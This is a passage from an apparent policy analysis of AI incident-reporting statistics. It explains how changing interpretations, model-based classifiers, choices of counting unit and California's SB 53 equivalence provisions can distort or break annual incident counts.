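The interpretation of a definition can also change while its wording stays the same. An organization can test for this by having its current staff or software reclassify the same set of perhaps 200 past events each year. If reviewers called 50 of them reportable last year and 65 this year, at least part of any rise in the annual count comes from how reviewers apply the definition. The test is especially useful when an AI model classifies the events, because a new version may suddenly change which ones are classified as reportable.

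Sidhu and colleagues list the counting unit as an unsolved problem, because a recurring failure could count as one incident or many. A developer can avoid choosing by publishing both the number of events and the number of distinct flaws behind them. Anthropic's test incidents would then appear as seven runs and four incidents. Giving the date of the event as well as the date of disclosure would keep readers from mistaking an old case for a new one.

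Changes in the law can break a series even if no company changes its practice. SB 53 allows California to designate federal reporting rules that are substantially equivalent to its own or stricter. Developers could then meet the state's requirement by following a stricter federal rule, which would probably bring in more reports. But the state's series would end when they switched, unless they kept marking the reports that met California's definition.
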